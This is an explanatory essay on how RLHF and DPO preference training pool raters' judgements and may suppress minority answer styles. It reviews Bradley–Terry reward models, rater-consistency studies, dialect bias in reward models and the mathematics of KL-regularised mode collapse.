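# Whether pooled preference training erases minority interaction styles

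## How preference training combines many people's judgements

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained to answer people rather than just continue their text. Part of that training uses preference judgements. People read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they marked. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and leading chat models have relied on it or closely related methods ever since.

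The judgements come from many people, who like different kinds of reply. Some want a long, encouraging reply with headings, and others want two plain sentences. Critics of RLHF argue that pooling everyone's choices favours the majority, and that styles fewer people want then vanish from the model. Assessing this claim requires knowing how the pooling works and what "vanish" means, since critics use the word for several different losses.

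### From comparisons to a chat model

A base model is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows how later training changes its output. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages added, answers in two sentences and stops. Some of that change comes from instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good examples of questions with answers. Preference training follows, and Lambert describes its effect as largely stylistic.

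The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so a fairly small team can produce many comparisons. The researchers used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

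From the comparisons they trained a reward model, which is itself a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number: a score for how good an answer is. Nobody tells the reward model what the right scores are. Training infers them from the choices, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

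Here x is the request, A and B are two answers to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees x picks A over B. The term r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both does not change the probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being picked. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

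With the reward model in hand, the company turns to the chat model. It lets the model write answers to a fresh set of prompts, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The goal has two parts:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here π is the chat model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a request x. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the training prompts and the answers that π gives to them. π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the chat model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π_ref. It is zero when the two agree, and in training it is averaged over the prompts. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a larger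 β keeps π closer to π_ref even where moving further would raise the average score.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a chat model that strays far enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that it helps to keep the answers varied. (The symbol is a trap for anyone who reads further. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, put 1/β where the formula above has β, so that a larger β in their survey means a weaker pull back.)

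*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same goal but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the chat model directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer and lowering that of each rejected one relative to the reference model.

Current recipes are much longer than this, with many rounds and other kinds of training mixed in. Language models now make some of the comparisons that people used to make, though Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the proportion of human to model comparisons used for the latest models. But most preference tuning is still based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

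### Style, minority style and legitimate preference

Interaction style is how an assistant answers, as distinct from what it says. It covers length, tone, directness, formality, formatting and whether the assistant asks follow-up questions. Lambert illustrates it with a person who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. In one reply, the assistant tells them that they'll be fine and should practise a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking. In another, it calls the situation stressful and the panic normal, and suggests one practice run and then some rest. The two replies give nearly the same advice in different manners. Manner and content overlap somewhat, since a warmer reply usually contains a few claims that a curt one leaves out, but the distinction is still clear enough to be useful.

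A minority style is a style that a stable but smaller share of users prefers to the usual one. For example, some users might choose a terse reply without bullet points in request after request, while most choose something fuller. Someone who picks the short answer on Monday and the long one on Tuesday, for no reason they could name, does not have a stable preference, and their choices add noise to the data. A minority in this sense does not have to match any demographic group.

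A preference is legitimate if an assistant can meet it without making the answer false, unsafe or harmful to others. Wanting a blunt verdict on a draft essay is legitimate, but wanting praise whatever the essay's quality is not, because the assistant would have to mislead the writer. Legitimacy can also depend on the question. A preference for one-line answers is legitimate for most questions, but not for a question about medicines when a necessary warning won't fit in one line.

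### Where the rater drops out

Suppose 100 raters compare two accurate answers to a request, one long and warm, the other short and plain. Eighty prefer the long, warm answer and 20 prefer the short, plain one. Each rater would choose the same way next week and on similar requests.

A company takes one vote from each rater, and 80% prefer the long answer to the short one. It then fits a reward model to the votes. The scores that make those votes most probable put the long answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39 points. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a probability of 80%, which matches the split among the raters exactly. But the reward model reproduces the split with a single ranking, long above short, that applies to everybody. The effect of the 1.39-point lead during optimisation depends heavily on β, and a modest lead can produce a model that very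 strongly favours long answers.

The record of each vote contains the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not who made the choice. Even if a company knows which contractor cast which vote, the fit does not use that information, because the score r(x, y) depends only on the request and the answer. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

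Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context: anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, where perhaps 80% of customers come from high-income families. Most of those customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, seriously harming the students who need it. This example concerns content, but the same mechanism applies to style, because the data omit a rater's taste for brevity just as they omit a family's income.

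Once the names are removed, the pooled data cannot show whether a population contains a minority with its own style. In the example above, 20 people reliably want short answers. If instead 100 people all had the same tastes, leaning towards the long answer but picking the short one a fifth of the time through haste or indifference, there would be no minority style for training to erase. With one vote per comparison, the pooled data and the scores would look the same in both cases.

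Agreement rates can't show whether people disagree because their preferences differ or because they make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A team would agree at about that rate if five in six people always wanted one style and the sixth always wanted the other, or if everyone wanted the same style but each person chose wrongly one time in six. Real teams presumably have some of both, and measuring how much of each requires repeated choices by identifiable people.

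Public datasets seldom allow that check. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on systems that adapt to individual users, reports that neither Chatbot Arena, the largest such collection, nor Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless answers keeps lasting user identities. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, does keep them, but its median volunteer made fewer than five contributions. *PEARL* singles out PRISM as the exception. In PRISM, the same person rates several answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and has also filled in a survey about what they want.

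Some projects discard individual judgements as well as the name. The MultiPref dataset holds four judgements on each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, but its official labels keep only the majority verdict. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward models that uses this dataset, instead trains on one of the four judgements, drawn at random to imitate ordinary RLHF collection. A random draw preserves the fifth of the votes that a group like the 20 holds. Under majority voting with four raters per comparison, the short answer would win less than 3% of the time and tie about another 15% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority vote before fitting a model.

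Raters' recorded choices can also differ from their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed written instructions and asked them to infer what the author of each prompt had wanted. They say the result reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries who were told to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. If the 20 raters in the example were using a rubric that favoured thorough answers, some would vote for the long answer despite preferring the short one, and the data would not record their own preference.

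### What "erased" could mean

If the company releases a chat model trained on the 80/20 votes, one of the 20 might complain that the short, plain style is gone. They might mean that the model almost never answers ordinary questions briefly when it has no instructions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this default collapse in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They write about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, but the definition fits style equally well. A narrow default is not necessarily a fault. They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, and then switches.

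The complaint might instead be about the reward model, which scores the short answer too low for the people who want it. In the example, it predicts the votes of the 80 perfectly and gets the 20 wrong every time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but that average doesn't show whose votes it gets wrong. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers they had not seen 69.6% of the time. This is reassuring about new labelers on average, but a few of them could still have fared much worse. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), an analysis of datasets for personalised training, therefore calculates how well a majority vote matches each user's choices.

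In the most serious form of erasure, the model can no longer produce a minority style even when someone asks for it. Dierking and colleagues use the term "steerability loss" for cases where instructions become less effective, so that another perspective appears only after stronger or less natural prompting, or not at all. They observed this in models they had deliberately trained towards one side of a value question. Requests for brevity may or may not lose their effect as easily.

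These losses can occur separately. A model may give long answers by default but still switch to two plain sentences when a user asks. Another model could conceivably give a short answer now and then by chance but be unable to give one reliably on request. Dierking and colleagues state explicitly that neither default collapse nor steerability loss implies the other. A reward model may rank the long answer first for everybody while the chat model still gives short answers fairly often, because a large β has kept it near a reference model that gave them. Conversely, a reward model that takes the user's identity as an input could score short answers correctly for the 20, but the assistant would still give those users long answers if it didn't receive the same information.

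A user who dislikes only the model's default style can ask for another with a one-line instruction, perhaps once per conversation, provided they know the model can answer differently. If the model can no longer produce the style they want, they would have to find another model.

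## How far users differ in the style they want, and what a poor fit costs them

The 20 hypothetical raters who wanted short, plain answers would each choose the same way next week and on similar requests. Real raters are less consistent, and how many minority styles training could erase depends on how much of their disagreement comes from lasting preferences.

### Four reasons to pick the short answer

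Suppose a rater picks the short answer when most people picked the long one. They may generally prefer short answers. They may usually prefer long ones but want a short one here, because the question was simple or they were in a hurry. They may have no preference and have picked one only because the form required a choice. Or they may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a paragraph they would have found useful.

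Repeated judgements by the same person can tell these reasons apart, provided they cover both the same pair of answers and other requests.

| Reason for the vote | Same pair, some days later | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stable taste | Short again | Mostly short |
| Situation | Short again if the circumstances are the same | Short for some kinds of request, long for others |
| Indifference | Close to a coin flip | No pattern |
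| Error | Usually long | Mostly long |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose further checks, such as rewording the request or changing the order of the answers. They also point out a problem that no consistency check can catch. One rater may read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive", so the two could consistently disagree even if they had the same taste. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives some idea of how much agreement depends on what raters are asked. Crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall verdict on each pair of answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

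Most datasets have no repeats, so researchers have looked for causes in the answers that people disagreed about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each answer for helpfulness. They set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, and found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Verbosity was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and that rater error plays a smaller part.

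That conclusion goes further than the coding can support. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets 356 words from one model and 53 from another. Length is an obvious reason for raters to disagree there, but a coder who sees the two answers can't know whether the person who picked the short one would pick it again. The coders also did not read pairs on which raters agreed, and those may differ in length just as often. The coding does show that style is often what separates the answers when raters disagree.

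A forced choice also hides people who would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. The prompts concerned social and cultural questions, so applying the result to style is a guess, though people may well be less particular about bullet points than about religion. If the result does apply to style, many of the 80 raters in the earlier example would have been content with the short answer, and some of the 20 with the long one.

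### How often people repeat their own choices

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to providing the data needed for the table. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

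Suppose each person has a settled leaning on each pair but chooses against it with probability e, independently each time. Their two choices then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e = 0.2. Under this assumption, a 68% match rate means people pick the answer they don't really favour about one time in five. The 100 like-minded people in the earlier example had the same error rate, so noise of this size is enough to produce a sizeable "minority" among people who share the same preference.

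The 68% estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people, and its margin of error is at least 10 points either way. Answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a mismatch. One answer in each pair used the person's stored memories while the other didn't, so the comparisons were only partly about style. Someone who hates bullet points might judge them far more consistently.

PRISM offers a larger but messier check. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, as Chua and colleagues note, and some of them happened to rate the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can hold if a few consistent people supplied many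 of the pairs while others supplied one or two. The 20% is probably the better guide, since a person with only two pairs reaches 50% with one inconsistent pair.

They then looked at 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange differently. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a standard greeting with an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real view and gave a number because the task required one, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, these proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Scores on a scale may also vary more than choices between two answers. A person could give a greeting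 50 one day and 100 the next and still prefer it to the same rival both times.

Much of the disagreement between different people also looks like error or indifference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers and hired labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where the same model had written both summaries, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them may have deferred to a colleague. But discussion should correct a missed mistake more easily than it changes a real preference for short summaries, so the increase suggests that many of the original disagreements were oversights.

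*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, at 37% and adds that much of it is thought to be random noise. The figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. It therefore measures how often staff and contractors disagreed, not how often ordinary users do. Random choices would produce 50% disagreement. We can't tell from the dataset how much of the 37% is noise, though the experience with summaries makes a large share plausible.

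Companies can reduce noise in ratings by averaging over more people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) finds that average ratings are moderately reliable with three or four raters per item and reach good reliability with about nine. But averaging removes an individual rater's lasting preferences along with accidental errors.

### Taste that depends on the situation

Some apparent inconsistency is reasonable, since a person might want a bare command when fixing code at work and a gentler explanation when reading about a diagnosis. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) demonstrates how to separate such shifts from lasting taste. Its simulated students judge six assistant personas on many questions. About 32% of the variation in their scores comes from lasting differences between student profiles, and 48% comes from changes between one question and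 the next within a session. Part of that 48% arises because the judging model's scores change when the answers appear in a different order. The percentages depend on how the researchers built the students, so they can't be applied to real users, but anyone with enough repeated judgements from real people could do the same analysis.

Designers of assistants already assume that users' preferences depend on the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants remember what tone and how much explanation a user likes, and when the user wants to be asked before the assistant acts. Its four simulated users want different things at work and in private life in 18 of 56 cases. The researchers took these preferences from transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and filled the gaps themselves. This is sensible for a test,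 but it provides little evidence about how real users' preferences vary.

Users disagree about how fixed their preferences are. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) let participants adjust a chatbot's style in several ways, one of which fixed the settings after an initial calibration. Participants who liked this version generally saw their preferences as static. Another participant said that "preferences tend to change over time" and wasn't sure the chatbot should remember them.

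### Room for personalisation

Disagreement between users matters for training only to the extent that each user is predictable. *When Personalization Meets Reality* describes the room for personalisation as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a user's choices and how consistently the user makes them. If the pooled model predicts 75% of someone's choices, and they are consistent enough for a perfect model of their taste to predict 90%, personalising could gain up to 15 percentage points. If a perfect model could predict only 76%, personalising could gain at most one point, however unusual their choices look.

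The paper measures the pooled side of this gap by checking how often each user agrees with the majority vote. Its one human dataset, TL;DR, contains comparisons of Reddit summaries from the project described above. The five most active raters each agreed with the majority between 81% and 87% of the time. In Personal-LLM, a simulated dataset, eight existing reward models stand in for users and agree with the majority between 33% and 93% of the time. The "user" at 33% would agree more often with the opposite of each majority verdict. A second simulated dataset, P-SOUPS, gives its six users opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so each agrees with the majority only 51% to 59% of the time.

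The simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, so personalisation could recover every point by which they fall short of 100%. For the human raters, the paper's table has a question mark under consistency. Their range of 81–87% could arise without any difference in taste. If five people with identical tastes judge every pair and choose against their taste 20% of the time, each will agree with the majority 81% of the time, counting their own vote. If they choose against it 15% of the time, the figure is 86%. This does not prove that the five raters were alike, and they may not all have judged every pair. But the TL;DR figures are not evidence that a personalised model would help them much.

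TL;DR isn't typical of chat, though, because summaries of Reddit posts leave little room for warmth, follow-up questions or headings, and five hired raters are a narrow sample of people. PRISM is broader, but *When Personalization Meets Reality* describes it as too small for modelling individual raters effectively.

Another test with real raters does find individual differences. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model examples of one person's past judgements and has it predict that person's next ones. The control uses examples from other people instead. With eight examples, the model predicted helpfulness judgements correctly 52.5% of the time from the person's own history and 48.3% from other people's. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%. The paper calls the individual variation "genuine" but "modest", which seems right. The advantage of about four points shows that a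 person's judgements have some consistency that other people's don't share, although this might reflect a stable reading of the instructions rather than a taste. Eight examples may also be too few to reveal the full extent of individual differences.

### The rankings of 115 Chatbot Arena users

A much more dramatic result comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site combines these votes into an overall ranking of models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a public release of votes from 13,383 users and computed a separate ranking for each of the 115 who had cast at least 25 votes. It then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

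Gârbacea and colleagues used two rating methods. Under Elo, a system from chess that raises or lowers a model's rating after every vote, the average correlation was 0.43. Under the Bradley–Terry model it was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users and that many have fundamentally different preferences.

The small number of votes per user seriously weakens this reading. The data cover 20 models, and each vote compares two of them, so a user with 25 votes has seen each model two or three times on average. A win rate based on so few comparisons has a standard error of about 30 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were spread evenly from 25% to 75%, then by a rough calculation, the ranking produced by a user with exactly average taste would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.4 after 25 votes.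 The correlation would be about 0.6 after 59 votes, which is close to the average number of queries per user in the study. The observed 0.43 is therefore not far from what chance alone could produce if users had no unusual preferences.

The gap between the two methods also suggests that sparse data is distorting the results. Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same curve to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, and here the researchers applied both to the same votes. A user's taste can't depend on which method they run. But Bradley–Terry is unreliable with sparse data: a model that has won both of its contests gets an extremely high score, and one that has lost both gets an extremely low one, even if its opponents were the strongest in the set. Elo limits these extremes by starting every model at the same rating and moving it by at most 32 points per vote. Gârbacea and colleagues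 suggest instead that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away. That would make it hard to explain how an overall ranking emerged from thousands of users whose preferences are unrelated to it.

The reported confidence interval for Elo, 0.39 to 0.48, describes the uncertainty about the average correlation across users. It treats each user's correlation as exact, even though noise within each ranking pulls nearly all the correlations towards zero. Splitting each user's votes in half would show whether the two halves produce similar rankings. Simulating users who all share the average taste, with the same numbers of votes as the real users, would show how low noise alone pushes the correlations.

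There is some evidence that users' rankings differ in predictable ways. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ranking of models from the topics they asked about and the way they wrote. This cut the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry compared with assuming that everyone has the average ranking. However, they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design by its performance on those same users, which inflates the measured improvement. Users who ask about history may also rank the models differently from users who ask about code because some models answer history questions better, even if the users' tastes in style are ordinary.

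### What happens when a chatbot changes its manner

A style that a user dislikes may only irritate them. It does more harm if they misunderstand the answer, fail at the task or feel insulted. Distinguishing these outcomes requires experiments that vary the style and measure more than whether people liked it.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 470 people in the United States. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a city map. A chatbot guided 312 of them along a fixed route, using a warm, encouraging style with 155 and a brief, task-focused style with 157. The other 158 followed written step-by-step instructions without a chatbot.

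The friendly chatbot scored about six points higher than the direct one on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, a small to moderate effect. More of its users also found the embassy, 76% against 62% for the direct version. So a chatbot's manner can affect whether people succeed, at least in a short task under time pressure. Tone may not be the only cause, since the friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused. The group with plain written instructions did best.

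This is good evidence about which style works better on average, but it doesn't test fit, because nobody asked the participants beforehand which style they preferred. The direct group therefore contained both people who like directness and people who don't. Style explained only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. Some participants may have done better with the direct version, and the averages would hide them. The researchers looked for a difference between men and women and found no reliable one.

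Success also did not reliably predict satisfaction. People who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy. Satisfaction ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a style has harmed someone.

A longer study, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), points in a similar direction. It tested an exercise-coaching chatbot with and without empathy. The empathetic version strengthened people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, more than the other version did. Participants kept exercising whichever version they used. Only 13 people completed the study, and each used both versions, so the effects of one may have carried over into the other.

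To measure the effect of a poor fit, an experimenter would have to identify each person's preferred style, check that it is stable, and then randomly assign people to a chatbot that matches it or one that doesn't. None of these studies did that, so the claim that a mismatched style makes users understand less or fail more often is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

### Speakers of African American English

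The evidence of harm is more direct for dialect, which overlaps with style because an assistant can say much the same thing in different varieties of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 test items into the dialect, including the prompt, the better answer and the worse answer in each. The content stayed roughly the same, so a fair reward model should still have scored the better answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated items, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

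When a user asked in mainstream English for the PIN of a partner's phone, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN. When the same exchange was written in African American English, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. A chat model trained on such scores might be less safe for people who write in the dialect, but Mire and colleagues did not train one to test this.

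They also tested whether reward models score the dialect itself lower. All 17 models gave lower scores to the African American English versions of the machine-translated answers. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly from Twitter, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. Part of the penalty on translated text may therefore be due to awkward translation. Speakers of the dialect had judged one translation tool's output to be only moderately natural. The human-written texts are an imperfect check too, because they had no prompt and reward models normally score answers to one.

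Some dialect speakers may prefer an assistant that answers in standard English. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), speakers of African American English compared chatbots that used the dialect to varying degrees with versions in standard English. They often rated the written dialect chatbots below the standard ones. Spoken chatbots did better when they had an African American voice and used the dialect lightly. The participants judged prepared conversations rather than their own, but the results suggest that a person's group is an unreliable guide to the style they prefer.

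Speakers may object to how the assistant treats them. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) collected ratings of GPT-3.5's replies to people writing in different varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian, Irish and Jamaican English. Compared with replies to standard varieties, raters found replies to the other varieties worse for stereotyping (by 19%), demeaning content (25%), condescension (15%) and comprehension of the message (9%). Stereotyping and comprehension got worse when the model imitated the writer's dialect. Most people would consider a condescending reply or a misread question a fault, rather than a matter of taste. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the study doesn't isolate preference training as the cause. A model can fail to understand Jamaican English just because its training data contained little of it.

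### Second-language and neurodivergent users

A chatty default could plausibly harm second-language readers, who might lose the main point among idioms and asides, and autistic users, who might prefer literal wording to hints and reassurance. Dyslexic users might find short paragraphs easier. An experiment like the embassy task could test these possibilities, but Derner and colleagues restricted their sample to neurotypical people whose first language was English and excluded anyone who reported dyslexia. This is a normal precaution to keep other influences out of the comparison, but it means we can't tell from the success rates of 76% and 62% whether the friendly version would have helped or hindered these users.

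## How optimisation turns a majority into near-unanimity

Raters' votes affect users only through the trained chat model. In the earlier example, the reward model's 1.39-point gap reproduces the 80/20 split, so the distortion arises in the next step, when training optimises the chat model against the scores. At a common setting of the KL penalty, a chat model that fully optimises its objective gives the long answer about 999,999 times in a million.

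### The formula for two answers

Take a request with only two possible answers, A and B. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, a the probability that the reference model gives A, and q the probability that the trained model gives A. The Bradley–Terry fit sets the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

With two answers, the training objective from the first section becomes:

q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B) − β·[q·ln(q/a) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − a))]

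The first two terms are the average score and the rest is the KL penalty. At the best value of q, a small change in q no longer improves the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

r(A) − r(B) = β·[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]

Now replace the left-hand side with ln(p/(1 − p)), divide by β and take exponentials:

q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Each fraction is the odds of A against B. The trained model's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent result and note that it applies to both RLHF and DPO because they have the same optimum.

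The exponent does the damage. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80/20 split means odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, β = 1 leaves those odds alone and the trained model gives the long answer 80% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds become 4 to the 10th power, about a million to one, or 99.9999%. Much narrower majorities also grow:

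| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a model that had split its answers evenly switches to the long one every time. Its average score rises by 0.69, half of the 1.39-point gap. Its KL divergence from the reference model also rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), but the objective multiplies that by β to get the penalty. At β = 0.1, the gain is therefore 0.69 and the penalty is 0.07. At β = 1, the two cancel, and the model does better somewhere between an even split and always giving the long answer.

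### What the reference model contributes

Reference models seldom give the two answers equal probability. Suppose a reference model writes plain text in 5% of its answers and uses headings and bullet points in the rest, and that all answers in a given style earn the same score. The formula then applies to the two styles as it does to two answers, with a = 0.05 for the plain style.

If half the raters prefer the plain style, the odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the style's share stays at 5% at every β. If 60% prefer it, its share rises to 7% at β = 1 and to 75% at β = 0.1. If 40% prefer it, its share falls to 3% at β = 1 and to 0.09% at β = 0.1.

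So a large β keeps the mix of styles close to the reference model's, and a small β makes nearly all responses use the style with more votes. In the 60% case, the two styles become equally common at a β of about 0.14. That value would differ for a request with different votes or starting odds, and no single β reproduces the raters' shares on every request.

Both effects can reduce a minority style's share at once. If 20% of raters prefer the plain style and the reference model uses it 5% of the time, its share after training is 1.3% even at β = 1, where there is no sharpening. In principle, the reference model could instead preserve a minority style, but for a style with 20% support to keep a 20% share at β = 0.1, the reference model would have to use it 99.9996% of the time.

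*SAGE* (2026), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, describes a similar difficulty. Because the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, training tends to neglect valid solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal chat model departs from the raters' preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. The problem would therefore remain even if the reward model did not squeeze many tastes into one score or learn from too few votes. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the chat model virtually disregards the minority. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, if more than 70% of raters prefer one kind of answer, the chat model gives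 that kind more than 99% of the time.

Much of their argument concerns the reference model. They show that its influence persists when KL is replaced by any of a broad family of other divergences. They also looked for the effect in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

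This experiment is weaker evidence about style than it seems, because it compares the probabilities of two exact texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so a text with 50 extra words is usually far less probable than its shorter rival. This can be true even if the model writes long answers most of the time, because the probability is spread over so many different long answers. Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that differences in length explain the lopsided figures. A style's share of the model's output depends on the combined probability of all the answers in that style, which they did not measure.

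In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without voting theory. They start from arbitrary scores and calculate the odds between any two answers at the optimum. If the reference model gives both equally often, a lead of 0.1 points at β = 0.001 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the scores are equal, the odds stay where the reference model had them, whatever β is. A company therefore can't make a rare style more common by weakening the penalty unless that style scores higher.

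Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure comes from maximising the average score, and that the KL term only counteracts it. This second account fits the formula better. In Xiao and colleagues' example of a 51/49 split with no KL penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time. Adding the penalty reduces this effect, but not enough at the usual settings, and it also carries over the reference model's tendencies.

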